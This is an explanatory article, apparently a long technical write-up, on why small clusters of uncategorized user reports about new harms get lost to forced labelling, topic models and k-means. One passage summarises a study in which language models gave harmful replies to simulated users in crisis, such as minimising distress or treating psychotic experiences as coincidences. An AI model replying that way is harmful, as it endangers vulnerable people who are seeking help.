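# Clustering uncategorized user reports to find new kinds of harm

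## Reports that fit no category, and the stages at which a small group can be lost

Social media companies, consumer authorities, hospitals and AI developers collect user reports, messages in which people tell them that something wrong or harmful has happened. The organisation usually sorts these reports by a harm taxonomy, a fixed list of categories such as spam, harassment or threats. The category often determines which team reads a report and where it appears in the yearly statistics. Reports that fit no category go under "other" or carry no label, and together they form the residual pool.

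A taxonomy can list only the harms its designers thought of. The residual pool, which holds the reports that fit no category, is therefore an obvious place to look for an emerging harm, meaning one that is missing from the taxonomy and is new, newly frequent or newly noticed. Large pools hold more text than a team can read while looking for patterns, so analysts use software to group similar reports and language models to summarize each group in a few sentences. A minority cluster, a small set of reports about one kind of harm, may come out as its own group. It may instead undergo absorption, in which the software places it inside a larger group whose name or description does not mention it.

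The number of reports in a group is a poor guide to how serious the problem is. Mitchell, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of patient safety event report categories at one large academic hospital*, sorted 177 reports from operating rooms by type. Administrative problems were the most common type, with 55 reports, but most of them hurt nobody. Some types with only two or three reports were far more often tied to patient harm, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that a hospital might treat these without urgency because they are infrequent.

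### How a report reaches the pool

A reporter may pick "other" because none of the options on a form fits. Some forms have only a text box, so every report arrives without a category and stays that way until someone assigns one. Other systems sort reports with a classifier, a program trained on past examples to attach one of the known labels to a text. For some texts, it returns no label.

Some of the most detailed public figures come from Bluesky (2026), a social network that ended 2025 with 41.41 million users. Its users sent 9.97 million reports that year, and 2.21 million of them (22%) were classed as "Uncategorized". Some of these came from users who chose "Other", an option the company kept on the form for novel or hard-to-categorize harms. The rest were older reports. The company moved from 6 broad categories to 39 specific reasons in 2025, and staff marked older reports as "Uncategorized"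 when they could not confidently place them in the new scheme. A clustering algorithm run on all 2.21 million reports would therefore be working with new kinds of harm mixed with ordinary complaints whose old labels did not carry over. Bluesky expects the category to shrink as people take up the new form, so a smaller category would not be evidence of fewer unlisted harms.

Named categories can also contain a large "other" group of their own. Bluesky split harassment into finer types: hate speech (55,400 reports), targeted harassment (42,520), trolling (29,480) and doxxing, the publication of someone's private details (3,170). These account for about 130,000 of 1.99 million harassment reports. The remaining 1.86 million, or 93%, are in "Harassment-Other", partly because it took in all of the old category "Anti-Social Behavior" and partly because much of the conduct is rude without breaking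 a rule. These reports are nearly as good a place to look for unlisted harms as the top-level "other", but a study that takes only the top-level "other" will miss them because they technically have a category.

The options on a report form also limit what the platform can count. In November 2025 Bluesky added the reason "Unlabeled Adult Content", and users filed 83,270 reports under it within six weeks. They had presumably come across such posts before, but the form had no option for them.

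Other systems work at very different scales. SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, handled 1,302 cases in 2025, according to its *Report Harmful Content* figures. Harassment, the largest category, made up only 13% of them, and staff refer people elsewhere when they report a harm the service doesn't cover, such as sextortion. The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection regulator, received 6.5 million reports in 2024 and sorted them into 29 top categories, according to its *2024 Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book*. Twenty reports about something new would be 1.5% of the charity's annual cases, which an attentive employee might well notice, but only 0.0003% of the regulator's annual reports.

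### Labels that a new complaint gets anyway

Many complaints about something new never enter the pool of uncategorized reports because of forced labelling, in which a form or a classifier gives them the nearest known category.

Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023), in *Cleaning Up the Streets*, interviewed 25 people who had recently flagged posts on social media. Few had consulted the platform's rules. Most decided for themselves that a post was bad and then looked for the closest option, but the options did not cover every kind of violation they met. *Shouting into the Void*, for which the writers' organisation PEN America and the non-profit Meedan interviewed nearly two dozen writers, journalists and specialists, describes the same problem for people under attack. One security specialist explained that a user often has to choose between reporting a post as a threat and reporting it as abuse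 of a particular group, and that choosing "threat" leaves out what makes the threat serious. A video creator did not know whether calling a trans woman a man counted as hate speech or as harassment, so she blocked the account without reporting it, which left no report for an algorithm to cluster.

Meta and TikTok told PEN America that their reviewers check each post against all policies, whichever category the user picked. PEN America could not verify this. Even if it is true, the category still determines which set of reports the text is in when an analyst later looks for patterns.

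With classifiers the mechanism is easier to state exactly. Take an invented report: a woman writes that a former partner has built a chatbot from her old private messages and talks to the imitation. The platform's taxonomy has $K$ categories. For a text $x$ the classifier computes a score $p_k(x)$ for each category $k$, the scores add up to 1, and the label is the category with the highest score:

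$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{k} \; p_k(x)$$

A classifier that must pick the highest-scoring category will label a report "impersonation" if it scores 0.55 for "impersonation", 0.30 for "privacy" and 0.15 for "spam", because it has no option for "none of these". *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) calls this the closed setting, where every text of a new kind is misfiled under an old one. Open-set classification also allows the answer "unknown". The simplest open-set method returns "unknown" whenever the highest score falls below a threshold $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.5$ the report is still labeled impersonation, but at $\tau = 0.6$ it goes to the residual pool. A high threshold fills the pool with ordinary complaints, while a low one keeps new kinds of complaints out. The survey notes that a good threshold is hard to choose because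 it depends on how many texts of unknown kinds will arrive, which nobody knows beforehand.

One refinement, described in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), is to send texts the classifier is uncertain about to a language model, along with the most likely labels. The model picks one of the labels or answers "out of scope". The researchers trained it by showing it texts with only wrong labels to choose from. This method can miss new kinds of harm, because the classifier can confidently mislabel a new complaint written in familiar words, and that complaint then never reaches the language model.

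Language models have a mixed record of choosing "none of these" when it is correct. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), Tam, Wu and colleagues gave 28 models exam questions and replaced the correct answer with "None of the above"; performance fell by 30–50%. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a test closer to sorting user reports, though it also used other material. Four open-weight models were shown documents that belonged to none of sixteen categories. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 7B rejected between 3.1% and 20.1% of them, depending on the wording of the prompt, and filed most of the rest under a known category. gpt-oss-20b and Qwen 3 32B rejected between 37.2% and 64.2%. A model that rejected everything would have scored 100%, so these figures measure how readily the models reject documents, not how well they distinguish misfits from ordinary documents.

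*Agentic Clustering* (2026) reports a much better result and includes the missing control. Its classifier sorted short requests to a digital assistant and could use a described "Out of scope" category. It set aside 891 of 1,000 requests that belonged nowhere, many of them close to a known category, and wrongly set aside only 96 of 4,500 that did belong. Forced labelling is therefore avoidable. But the category's description limits it to texts "genuinely outside the taxonomy, not just a poor fit", and a report of a new kind of harm will often look like a poor fit. The woman with the chatbot double has a complaint somewhat like impersonation, so a classifier following that description could label it as impersonation.

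*Using multiclass classification to automate the identification of patient safety incident reports* describes a classifier that sorted hospital reports by their words, without regard to meaning. One report was about a patient whose condition was deteriorating, but it included a long list of drugs and doses, and the classifier labeled it a medication problem.

### Complaints, harms and wrongs

Platforms tend to call anything a user might report a "harm", which causes trouble later. A complaint is a statement that someone is dissatisfied. A harm is a setback to someone's health, money, reputation or peace of mind, which others can at least try to measure. A wrong is treatment that a person had a right not to receive.

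Users sometimes report things that aren't wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research on video games in which players flagged teammates they blamed for losing a match. The players used the misconduct channel to express annoyance, but playing badly isn't misconduct. An act can also be wrong without causing measurable harm. If the former partner in the invented case keeps his chatbot to himself, the woman loses no money and nobody mistakes the imitation for her. She would never have known about it if a friend hadn't told her. Many people would still say that he had no right to use her private messages this way.

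Grouping software sorts complaints, but whether a group describes a wrong is a separate judgement. For example, a large and clearly distinct group may consist of complaints from players who are upset about losing. An organisation that ranks groups by damage done will put the chatbot reports near the bottom of its list, if they are listed at all.

### Embeddings, clusters and topics

Software that groups texts first converts each one into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred long. A trained model computes these lists so that texts it treats as similar get lists that are close together. If each list had only two numbers, one could plot the texts as points on a map. "My account was hacked" and "someone got into my profile" would be neighbours, although they share hardly a word, and "my parcel never came" would be some distance away. The model's training determines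 which texts count as similar, and this may not match what a safety analyst would consider the same kind of harm.

A cluster is a set of reports that an algorithm has grouped as similar, usually because their embeddings lie near one another. A person or a language model then names the cluster based on the words or examples in it.

Topic models are another family of methods, and many of them start from word counts. A topic is a set of word probabilities or weights learned from which words occur together in the texts. One topic might give high probability to "password", "login" and "hacked". A report can draw on several topics, such as 70% hacked accounts and 30% refunds, whereas most clustering algorithms put each report into one cluster or none.

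### Five stages

A small cluster of reports survives if it passes five stages: the reports are pooled, grouped, shown, and described in the summary, and a reader recognises them as a distinct wrong. Suppose twenty people write to a platform in one month, each about a chatbot that a former partner has made from the person's own messages. That month, the platform's pool of reports that fit no category holds 10,000. All the numbers here are invented.

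Six of the twenty users choose "impersonation" on the form, and their reports go to the impersonation team. Fourteen choose "other", and their reports go into the pool. The prevalence of the new harm, its share of all reports in the pool, is 0.14%.

At the grouping stage, the algorithm puts eleven of the fourteen reports into a cluster of their own. The other three are mostly about the break-up, so they end up in a cluster with 900 reports about quarrels between former partners. With slightly different settings, that larger cluster might have absorbed all fourteen.

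A small group can also be lost at the display stage, because the platform's dashboard doesn't show groups of fewer than ten reports. A group of eleven reports passes. But people sometimes report the same thing more than once. A city council member told PEN America that she often reported one post several times under different categories. If one user sent three of the eleven reports and the rest came from different people, there would be only nine reporters, and a minimum of ten reporters would hide the group.

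A small group can be lost when a language model describes each group in one sentence. "Users report chatbots that imitate them, made from their private messages" would identify the new harm. "Users raise concerns about impersonation and AI" would also be accurate, but it would omit what is new about the reports.

A small group can still be lost at the recognition stage, even when the sentence describing it is a good one. An analyst reads that sentence among forty others. She knows the platform's rule on impersonation, which covers accounts that deceive people about who is behind them, and she can file the group under it. The group stays separate only if she notices that the chatbots in these reports don't deceive anyone and that the complaint is about something else.

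A cluster's chance of surviving all five stages is the product of its chances of passing each one, given that it passed the earlier stages. If each chance were 80%, the product would be $0.8^5$, or about 33%. At 90% each, it would be 59%. Testing whether an algorithm can recover small clusters from a test collection measures only one of these chances, so the overall chance can be poor even if the algorithm scores well. Some losses are also easier to repair than others. An analyst can run a better algorithm on the same pool next year if the reports still exist (the FTC purges its own after five years), but that won't recover the six reports filed under "impersonation", because they are outside the pool.

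### Where the evidence comes from

Few published studies use a platform's own reports that fit no category. Bluesky gives the number of such reports it has and explains that number, but doesn't say what the reports are about. Most of what researchers know about grouping and summarising such texts comes from substitutes: hospital incident reports, consumer complaints, product reviews, forum posts, logs of conversations with chatbots, and public comments to government agencies. Other studies use standard test collections in which every text has a known category, and the researchers hide some of the labels.

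Hospital incident reports are probably the closest comparison to user reports, because they too are free text about something that went wrong. *From free text to clusters of content in health records* draws on a national collection of more than 13 million incident reports from England and Wales, which operators had sorted by hand into 15 top-level categories. The clustering covers 3,229 reports from one London hospital. Hospital reports differ from a platform's in ways that could matter. For example, many come from staff who share a professional vocabulary, which makes the reports easier to group.

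Research is also biased towards common kinds of report. *Does one size fit all?*, a study of how to evaluate language models on hospital reports, used 47,243 reports from 7 of 26 event categories, partly because those seven made up 56% of all reports. The smallest of the seven still accounted for 3%, about twenty times the share of the fourteen chatbot reports in the invented pool.

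## Topic models and what they do with rare topics

Topic models predate today's embeddings, and many analysts still rely on them, partly because they require only the texts. The analyst chooses the number of topics, and the software returns a list of words for each topic, along with the share of each topic in each report. Whether the fourteen invented reports about chatbots made from private messages would get their own topic depends on what the software optimises and how many topics the analyst allows.

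### Latent Dirichlet allocation

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. It is based on a simplified account of how people write that ignores word order. In this account, a writer chooses each word of a report by drawing a topic from the report's own mixture of topics, then drawing a word according to that topic's word probabilities.

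Let $\theta_{dk}$ be the share of topic $k$ in report $d$, and let $\phi_{kw}$ be the probability of word $w$ in topic $k$. The probability that a word in report $d$ is $w$ is then

$$p(w \mid d) = \sum_{k} \theta_{dk}\,\phi_{kw}$$

Nobody observes the topics or the mixtures. The software has only the words, and it searches for values of $\theta$ and $\phi$ that make the words people actually wrote as probable as possible. If $n_{dw}$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in report $d$, the quantity to maximise is the logarithm of the probability of the whole pool:

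$$L = \sum_{d}\sum_{w} n_{dw} \log \sum_{k} \theta_{dk}\,\phi_{kw}$$

Every word in the pool adds one equally weighted term to this sum. LDA also includes priors, which are assumptions about $\theta$ and $\phi$ that the analyst sets beforehand. They work like a small number of imaginary words added to the real counts.

Watanabe (2025), in *Distributed Asymmetric Allocation*, sets out a common fitting method called Gibbs sampling. The software first gives every word in the pool a random topic. It then goes through the words one at a time and draws a new topic for each, with a probability proportional to

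$$(M_{dk} + \alpha)\times\frac{N_{kw} + \beta}{N_{k} + V\beta}$$

Here $M_{dk}$ is the number of other words in the same report that currently belong to topic $k$. $N_{kw}$ is the number of times word $w$ belongs to topic $k$ anywhere in the pool, $N_k$ is the total number of words in topic $k$, and $V$ is the vocabulary size. The priors are $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Analysts usually repeat the whole pass between 1,000 and 3,000 times. The method samples from the likely arrangements instead of finding the single best one, but most of its samples make the text highly probable.

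One of the chatbot reports contains the word "messages" and sixty other words. Forty of those sixty currently belong to a large harassment topic, and twenty belong to a small topic that has begun to form around chatbots. "Messages" makes up 1% of the harassment topic and 3% of the small one. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta$ left out, the two scores are $40.5 \times 0.01 = 0.405$ and $20.5 \times 0.03 = 0.615$, so "messages" has a 60% chance of joining the small topic. If only five of the sixty words belonged to the small topic, the scores would be 0.555 and 0.165, and the chance would be 23%. A small topic therefore grows once several reports have many words in it, and otherwise it tends to lose its words to a larger topic.

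### Non-negative matrix factorization

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) starts from a table $X$ with one row for each report and one column for each word. Each cell contains the number of times the word occurs in the report, or a weight based on that number. NMF approximates the table by multiplying two much smaller ones. $W$ records how strongly each report draws on each of $K$ topics, and $H$ records how much weight each topic gives to each word. No entry may be negative, so topics can add to one another but never cancel out. The software looks for the $W$ and $H$ with the smallest squared error:

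$$\min_{W \ge 0,\; H \ge 0} \;\sum_{d}\sum_{w}\bigl(X_{dw} - (WH)_{dw}\bigr)^2$$

LDA works on raw word counts, but NMF can also use weighted ones. *How Many Topics?* (Greene, O'Callaghan and Cunningham, 2014) uses TF-IDF, a common weighting that raises the value of words that occur in few texts. "Chatbot" would then count for more than "account", which should help a small group of reports with a distinctive vocabulary. But NMF still minimizes the total error over all reports, so a slight improvement to a thousand reports can outweigh a large improvement to twenty.

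### How many words a topic helps to explain

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 reports of 60 words each, with 20 about the chatbots and 980 about familiar complaints. These numbers are also invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each report has one topic. The analyst allows the model one extra topic, which the software can use for either the chatbot reports or the familiar ones.

Gains in log probability are measured in nats. A word that gains 0.5 nats becomes about 1.65 times as probable under the model. If giving the twenty chatbot reports their own topic improved each of their 1,200 words by 0.5 nats, net of all other changes in the model, the total gain would be 600 nats.

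The extra topic could instead divide the 980 familiar reports into two subthemes, such as stolen passwords and locked accounts. This would raise the probability of each word by only about 2%, or 0.02 nats, but the familiar reports contain 58,800 words, so the total gain is 1,176 nats. The model therefore uses the extra topic to split the familiar reports, and the chatbot reports stay in whichever large topic fits them best.

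Collecting ten times as many reports of both kinds doesn't change this, because both gains would also be ten times as large. A larger share of chatbot reports would help, since forty of them would gain 1,200 nats. More topics would help too, because each further division of the familiar reports usually gains less than the one before. If the next division gained only 0.01 nats per word, its total gain would be 588 nats, 12 less than the gain from a chatbot topic, so the second extra topic would go to the chatbot reports.

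Fourteen reports in a pool of 10,000 are much less likely to get their own topic. Giving them one would raise the log-likelihood by 420 nats. Using that topic to divide the other 9,986 reports would raise it by more if the log-probability of each word rose by just over 0.0007 nats, which is an increase in probability of less than a tenth of one percent.

The squared error in NMF behaves similarly. Analysts often scale each row of $X$ so that its squared entries add up to 1. A topic that reduces the error by 0.3 on each of 20 reports then reduces the total error by 6, while a topic that reduces it by 0.01 on each of 980 reports reduces the total by 9.8.

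### Which topics the models find

Real models let a report mix several topics, and their priors also affect the result, so the arithmetic is only a guide. In *A Topic Coverage Approach to Evaluation of Topic Models*, Korenčić, Ristov and colleagues (2021) tested directly how many known topics a model recovers. They used 24,532 American political news articles with 133 reference topics, and 5,994 texts about microorganisms with 112. They fitted NMF, LDA, and a variant of LDA that lets some topics be more common than others, each with 50, 100 and 200 topics. They also fitted a nonparametric model, which learns the number of topics from the data, up to 300. They ran each setting ten times from different random starts.

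A reference topic counted as covered if at least one of the model's topics expressed the same concept, read as specifically as possible. If a broader topic had absorbed it, it counted as missed. There were far too many pairs of topics for people to compare them all, so three annotators judged 300 pairs and the researchers trained a classifier on their answers. The classifier agreed with the annotators nearly as well as they agreed with one another.

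The nonparametric model covered the most news topics, at 64%, and NMF with 200 topics covered the most biology topics, at 44%. LDA with 50 topics covered 14% of the news topics and 1% of the biology topics. Korenčić and colleagues point out that analysts often default to LDA with a modest number of topics.

The researchers then sorted the reference topics by size and divided them into four roughly equal groups. A topic's size was the number of texts in which it made up at least a tenth of the content. The table shows the share of topics that each model covered in the groups with the smallest and largest topics.

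| Model | News: smallest quarter | News: largest quarter | Biology: smallest quarter | Biology: largest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA, 50 topics | 0% | 40% | 0% | 2% |
| LDA, 200 topics | 34% | 49% | 4% | 26% |
| NMF, 50 topics | 6% | 42% | 3% | 33% |
| NMF, 200 topics | 50% | 40% | 33% | 44% |
| Nonparametric | 65% | 56% | 13% | 31% |

Models with few topics found almost only large topics, while models with more topics found topics of all sizes. Korenčić and colleagues give much the same explanation as the worked example: a model with few topics reproduces more of the text if it uses them for subjects that occur in many documents. But having more topics doesn't guarantee that a model will find the small ones, since LDA with 200 topics found only 4% of the smallest biology topics. The variant of LDA that allows for unequal topic sizes did hardly better, finding 6% of these and, like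 standard LDA, 34% of the smallest news topics.

The rarest quarter of biology topics each occurred in at most 9 of the 5,994 texts (0.15%), close to the 0.14% share that the fourteen chatbot reports made up. NMF with 200 topics found a third of these rare topics, which is better than the worked example might suggest. However, the texts were news articles, encyclopedia entries and scientific papers, most of them much longer than a typical user report, so the models had more words to learn each topic from.

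The reference topics also favoured the models. Both lists came from earlier studies in which people had picked out the topics that made sense from the output of topic models. Korenčić and colleagues chose such topics deliberately, because they feared that harder ones would give every model a low score and make the models impossible to compare. A subject that no topic model had ever found could not be on either list, so the figures of 64% and 44% probably overstate the share of a collection's topics that these models find.

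The nonparametric model covered 80% of concrete news topics, meaning those about a person, country, organisation or event, but 47% of abstract ones. NMF with 200 topics covered 71% and 37%, respectively. If the same pattern holds for user reports, complaints that all name one app will form a topic more easily than complaints about the same mistreatment through different apps.

Asking for 200 topics also gives the analyst 200 word lists to read, and many of them are poor. Korenčić and colleagues describe lists of unrelated words and lists that fuse two concepts. They suggest starting with the most coherent topics, meaning those whose main words tend to occur together in texts, but their results give little support for this. Across six measures of coherence and both collections, the correlation between a topic's coherence and whether it matched a reference topic ranged from −0.16 to 0.35. An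 analyst who reads the most coherent topics first and stops halfway could easily miss a rare one.

### Choosing the number of topics

The coverage results are a reason to ask for many topics, but the usual methods for choosing the number can lead to very few. In one method, the analyst plots the remaining squared error against the number of topics and looks for a bend, after which more topics reduce the error only a little. In the invented pool of 1,000 reports, the squares of all the rows add up to 1,000, and a topic for the chatbot reports would reduce the error by 6. The analyst would be unlikely to notice such a small drop on the plot, and would probably have stopped adding topics before reaching it.

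Another method is to choose the number of topics that gives the most stable result. Greene and colleagues tested this on eight collections of news articles and Wikipedia pages that already had category labels. For each number of topics from 2 to 12, they fitted NMF to the whole collection and to 100 random samples, each containing 80% of the texts. They then compared the top words of the topics from each sample with those from the whole collection, and averaged the agreement.

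The method often gave the same number of topics as there were labels, such as five for a collection of BBC news and six for one from the *Guardian*. But in several collections the score was also high at two topics. In these cases, Greene and colleagues generally found one small "outlier" topic and one large topic that merged the rest of the documents. For *Irish Times* articles from seven sections of the newspaper, for example, the two topics were sport and all other news.

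Smaller categories also disappeared at other settings that scored well. In a collection of BBC sports news with five categories, the score was highest with four topics, because athletics and tennis, the two smallest categories, shared one. In *New York Times* articles from 2003, a four-topic model also scored well, but cars and "dining & wine" did not appear as clear themes. These are whole newspaper sections, presumably much larger than a group of reports about a new harm would be.

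Stability is a poor guide to whether a model finds rare topics because the score compares only the topics that the model produces. A model that finds the chatbot reports in half of its runs gets a lower score for inconsistency than one that misses them in every run. Korenčić and colleagues later measured models' stability and coverage and found no correlation between the two.

Some models set the number of topics during fitting, but different models can end up with very different numbers for the same texts. *A Gamma-Poisson Mixture Topic Model for Short Text* (Mazarura, de Waal and de Villiers, 2020) compared two of them on 12,295 snippets from Google search results in eight categories. Unlike LDA, both models assume that each text has a single topic, as the worked example did. The paper's own model started with 400 possible topics and ended with about 26 in use. That was more than three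 times the number of categories, yet none of the topics was about engineering, a category with 369 snippets, or 3% of the collection. The other model ended with about 303 topics, at least two of them about engineering.

Mazarura and colleagues attribute the miss to the category's small size. In their model, a text is more likely to join a topic that already has many texts, which favours large topics. But they labelled the topics themselves, and they mention that an engineering topic could also have been labelled "Education-Science". Labelling may therefore explain part of the result.

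Size can't be the whole explanation either. The 26 topics included one about the internet broadcaster Chris Pirillo and one about quad bikes, and both subjects look much narrower than engineering. Snippets about a single person or product probably repeat the same few words, while snippets about engineering have less vocabulary in common. In the worked example, this repetition corresponds to a large gain per word, which can make up for a small number of words. Twenty reports that describe a new harm in similar terms would be more likely to get a topic than twenty that each describe it differently.

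### Rare topics that fill with common words

Two papers from 2025 are consistent with these earlier results. In *Constrained Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Guided Topic Modeling of Minority Topics*, Ebrahimi and Peltonen (2025) start from the observation that standard models, including newer ones that cluster embeddings, often overlook rare subjects. They guide the model with a list of relevant words, which someone looking for an unlisted harm may not have. Watanabe (2025) shows that a rare topic can be hard to recognise even when the model includes it.

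Watanabe used 444,206 sentences from speeches at the United Nations General Assembly between 1991 and 2017. In a labelled sample, 43.3% of the sentences were about security and only 3.6% were about democracy. The model received lists of typical words for six topics, so each topic was guaranteed a place in the model. The test therefore involved sorting sentences into known topics and cannot show whether a model would discover a rare topic.

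Ordinary LDA uses the same prior $\alpha$ for every topic, which amounts to assuming that all topics are equally common. Watanabe compared it with a version that adjusts each topic's prior during fitting. The equal priors made the topics too similar in size. Compared with the adjusted version, they gave the most frequent topics up to nearly 50% fewer sentences and the least frequent topics up to 100% more. The extra sentences in the rare topics came from common subjects. For example, the ten main words of the democracy topic under equal priors included "peace", which fits better under security. The adjusted version had "elections" instead.

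Adjusting the priors raised the overall F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 0.57 to 0.68 on a scale of 0 to 1. The two versions had roughly the same perplexity, a standard measure of how well a topic model predicts text, so an analyst who compared them by perplexity alone would have had no reason to prefer the more accurate one.

When Watanabe allowed very large adjustments to the priors, the security topic grew to 79% of the collection and accuracy fell sharply. The improvement from adjusting priors also depended on sequential sampling, in which the topics of one sentence in a speech influence those of the next. Without it, adjusting the priors had little or no effect on accuracy, which fits the weak results of the LDA variant in the coverage study. Short reports from different people don't follow on from one another as sentences in a speech do, so they may benefit less.

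Watanabe advises analysts to read the main words of the least frequent topics and to treat words from more common subjects as a sign that the priors need adjusting. This check could reveal that a topic about chatbots had filled with ordinary complaints about harassment. It would not help if the model had never formed a topic for the chatbot reports, because there would be no word list to read.

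## Clusters of similar texts, and when a large one absorbs a small one

Much of the newer software for sorting free text works by grouping embeddings instead of counting words. An algorithm's rule for where one group ends and the next begins largely determines what happens to a small group. K-means puts every text into a cluster and tends to merge small groups into large ones. HDBSCAN can pick out a small group, but it often leaves a third or more of the texts unclustered.

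### Absorption, fragmentation and noise

Suppose an analyst already knows which reports in a pool describe one particular wrong. Let $M$ be that set of reports, and let $C$ be one of the clusters the software produces. Two shares describe how they overlap:

$$\text{capture} = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{purity} = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|C|}$$

Capture is the share of all reports about a harm that are in a given cluster. Purity is the share of the cluster's reports that are about that harm. In the invented pool from earlier, eleven of the fourteen chatbot reports formed their own cluster, which has a capture of 79% and a purity of 100%. The other three ended up in the cluster about quarrels between former partners, which has a capture of 21% and a purity of 0.3%.

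A cluster absorbs $M$ when it captures at least half of $M$, consists mostly of reports about other subjects, and neither its name nor its description mentions the wrong. If all fourteen chatbot reports had joined the 900 about quarrels, capture would be 100% and purity 1.5%. With a description such as "quarrels between former partners, some about chatbots made from private messages", this would not count as absorption, even though the chatbot reports would still have no cluster of their own.

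Fragmentation means that reports of the same harm are split among several clusters, none of which contains half of them. These clusters may be small and pure. The reports may also be scattered among different large clusters, for example five under impersonation, five under privacy and four under break-ups, which makes the harm even harder to notice than if one cluster had absorbed it. Some algorithms also leave reports out of every cluster. Programmers call these reports noise, but they can still describe something serious.

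It can be hard to tell whether a group is fragmented. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) had four language models answer simulated users in crisis. They then used k-means to sort the 51,693 replies that another model had judged harmful into fifteen clusters. The model that named the clusters called three of them "Minimizing Emotional Distress". These three hold 20,477 replies, or 40% of the total, and the largest of them holds 11,430. They may not all show the same pattern. One consists mostly of replies to users with psychosis, and these replies treat the users' experiences as coincidences or interesting observations. The largest consists mostly of replies to users who are suicidal or depressed. Only someone who reads the replies can tell whether k-means split one pattern or the naming model gave several patterns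 the same name.

### How k-means divides a pool

K-means needs the analyst to choose the number of clusters, $K$. It then looks for the division of the pool with the smallest sum of squared distances between the reports and the centres of their clusters:

$$\min_{S_1,\dots,S_K} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \; \sum_{x \in S_k} \lVert x - \mu_k \rVert^2$$

$S_k$ is the set of reports in cluster $k$, and the centre $\mu_k$ is the average of their embeddings. The usual k-means procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, starts from $K$ provisional centres. It assigns each report to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its reports, and repeats these two steps until no report changes cluster. Every report ends up in a cluster, however poorly it fits, so k-means never discards a small group as noise.

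To see when a small group gets its own cluster, suppose each embedding is a single number. A pool has 980 familiar reports spread evenly between 0 and 10, and 20 reports about a new kind of harm, all at one point $x$ above 10. The analyst asks for two clusters.

If $n$ reports lie evenly along a stretch of length $\ell$, their sum of squares is about $n\ell^2/12$. Giving the 20 new reports their own cluster therefore leaves a total of $980 \times 100/12 \approx 8{,}167$, all of it from the familiar reports. K-means could instead cut the familiar reports in half at 5. The two halves contribute only about 2,042, but the new reports must now join the upper half, whose centre is at 7.5. This adds

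$$\frac{490 \times 20}{490 + 20}\,(x - 7.5)^2 \approx 19.2\,(x-7.5)^2$$

The new reports get their own cluster only if $2{,}042 + 19.2\,(x-7.5)^2$ is greater than 8,167, which happens when $x$ is above about 25.4. K-means can cut near 5.8 instead of 5, which gives a slightly lower total and raises the threshold to about 25.6. At that distance, the gap between the new reports and the nearest familiar one is more than one and a half times the range of the familiar reports. At $x = 20$, where the gap equals that range, halving the familiar reports gives a total of about 5,000, compared with 8,167 for giving the new reports their own cluster.

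The same calculation gives different thresholds for larger groups and for more clusters:

| New reports | Clusters | New reports get their own cluster if $x$ is above about |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 25.6 |
| 200 | 2 | 15.3 |
| 20 | 3 | 16.3 |
| 20 | 5 | 12.4 |

With cuts at equal intervals, the thresholds would be 25.4, 14.1, 16.1 and 12.2. Size, distance and the number of clusters can therefore make up for one another. Adding one cluster helps the 20 reports almost as much as having ten times as many of them. As with extra topics in a topic model, this is because cutting the familiar reports in two saves 6,125, but going from two parts to three saves only 1,134, and separating a small group can more easily save more than that.

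The 200 reports are also easier to notice than the 20 when neither group gets its own cluster. Just below 15.3, the 200 would share a cluster with about 150 familiar reports. They would still make up more than half of it, so this would not count as absorption. Just below 25.6, the 20 would share a cluster with about 410 familiar reports.

Lloyd's algorithm does not always find the smallest sum of squares. If $x$ is 20 and the starting centres are at 5 and 20, every report is already in the cluster with the nearest centre, so the algorithm stops with the new reports in their own cluster. Analysts often run k-means from several random starts and keep the run with the smallest sum of squares, but here they would discard the run that isolated the new kind of harm.

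### The uniform effect

Researchers call the tendency of k-means to produce clusters of similar size the uniform effect. For two clusters, He (2024), in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*, gives a formula that makes the cause visible. Minimizing the sum of squares is equivalent to maximizing

$$N_1 N_2 \,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the sizes of the two clusters. The product $N_1N_2$ is largest when the clusters are equally big. In the example, isolating the 20 new reports gives $980 \times 20 = 19{,}600$, while halving the familiar reports gives $490 \times 510 = 249{,}900$, nearly 13 times as much. Isolation wins only if it makes the squared distance between the centres more than 13 times as large, or nearly so.

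Xiong, Wu and Chen (2006), in *K-means clustering versus validation measures*, measured how much the sizes of k-means clusters vary. They found coefficients of variation (the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their average) of roughly 0.3 to 1.0. Because the coefficient describes the sizes as a whole, a low value doesn't rule out a single very small cluster. If 10,000 reports were split into one cluster of 14 and nineteen of about 526, the coefficient would be only about 0.2. The result is therefore good evidence that k-means evens out cluster sizes in general, but weaker evidence about any one small group.

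Letting a report belong partly to several clusters does not solve the problem. *Effect of cluster size distribution on clustering* (2020) found in experiments that fuzzy c-means, which allows partial membership, had a stronger uniform effect than ordinary k-means.

Real collections of text often have categories of very different sizes. Khalal, Djamai and colleagues (2026) write in *Imbalanced Data Clustering via Targeted Data Augmentation Using GMM and LLM* that the k-means criterion assumes clusters have equal volumes and equal shares of the data. In one of their test collections, which consists of titles of biology papers, the smallest category has about 0.04% as many texts as the largest.

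*Beyond Looking Up, Try Looking Around* (2026) shows how much an assumption about cluster sizes can matter when clustering short texts. It uses optimal transport, a technique that chooses all the cluster assignments jointly, and compares a conventional version with one designed for uneven categories. With the second version, accuracy rose from 47% to 82% on a collection of tweets and from 58% to 73% on a collection of Google News titles. On three other collections, the two versions differed by less than half a percentage point. Most of the accuracy lost to uneven sizes was therefore avoidable, at least with these texts. But accuracy counts every text equally, so a method that misplaced all fourteen chatbot reports in a pool of 10,000 would lose only 0.14 percentage points.

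The one-dimensional example also leaves out much about real embeddings, which contain hundreds of numbers. Reports about the same harm differ in many of those numbers, and they rarely lie at a single point far from all other reports.

### Choosing the number of clusters

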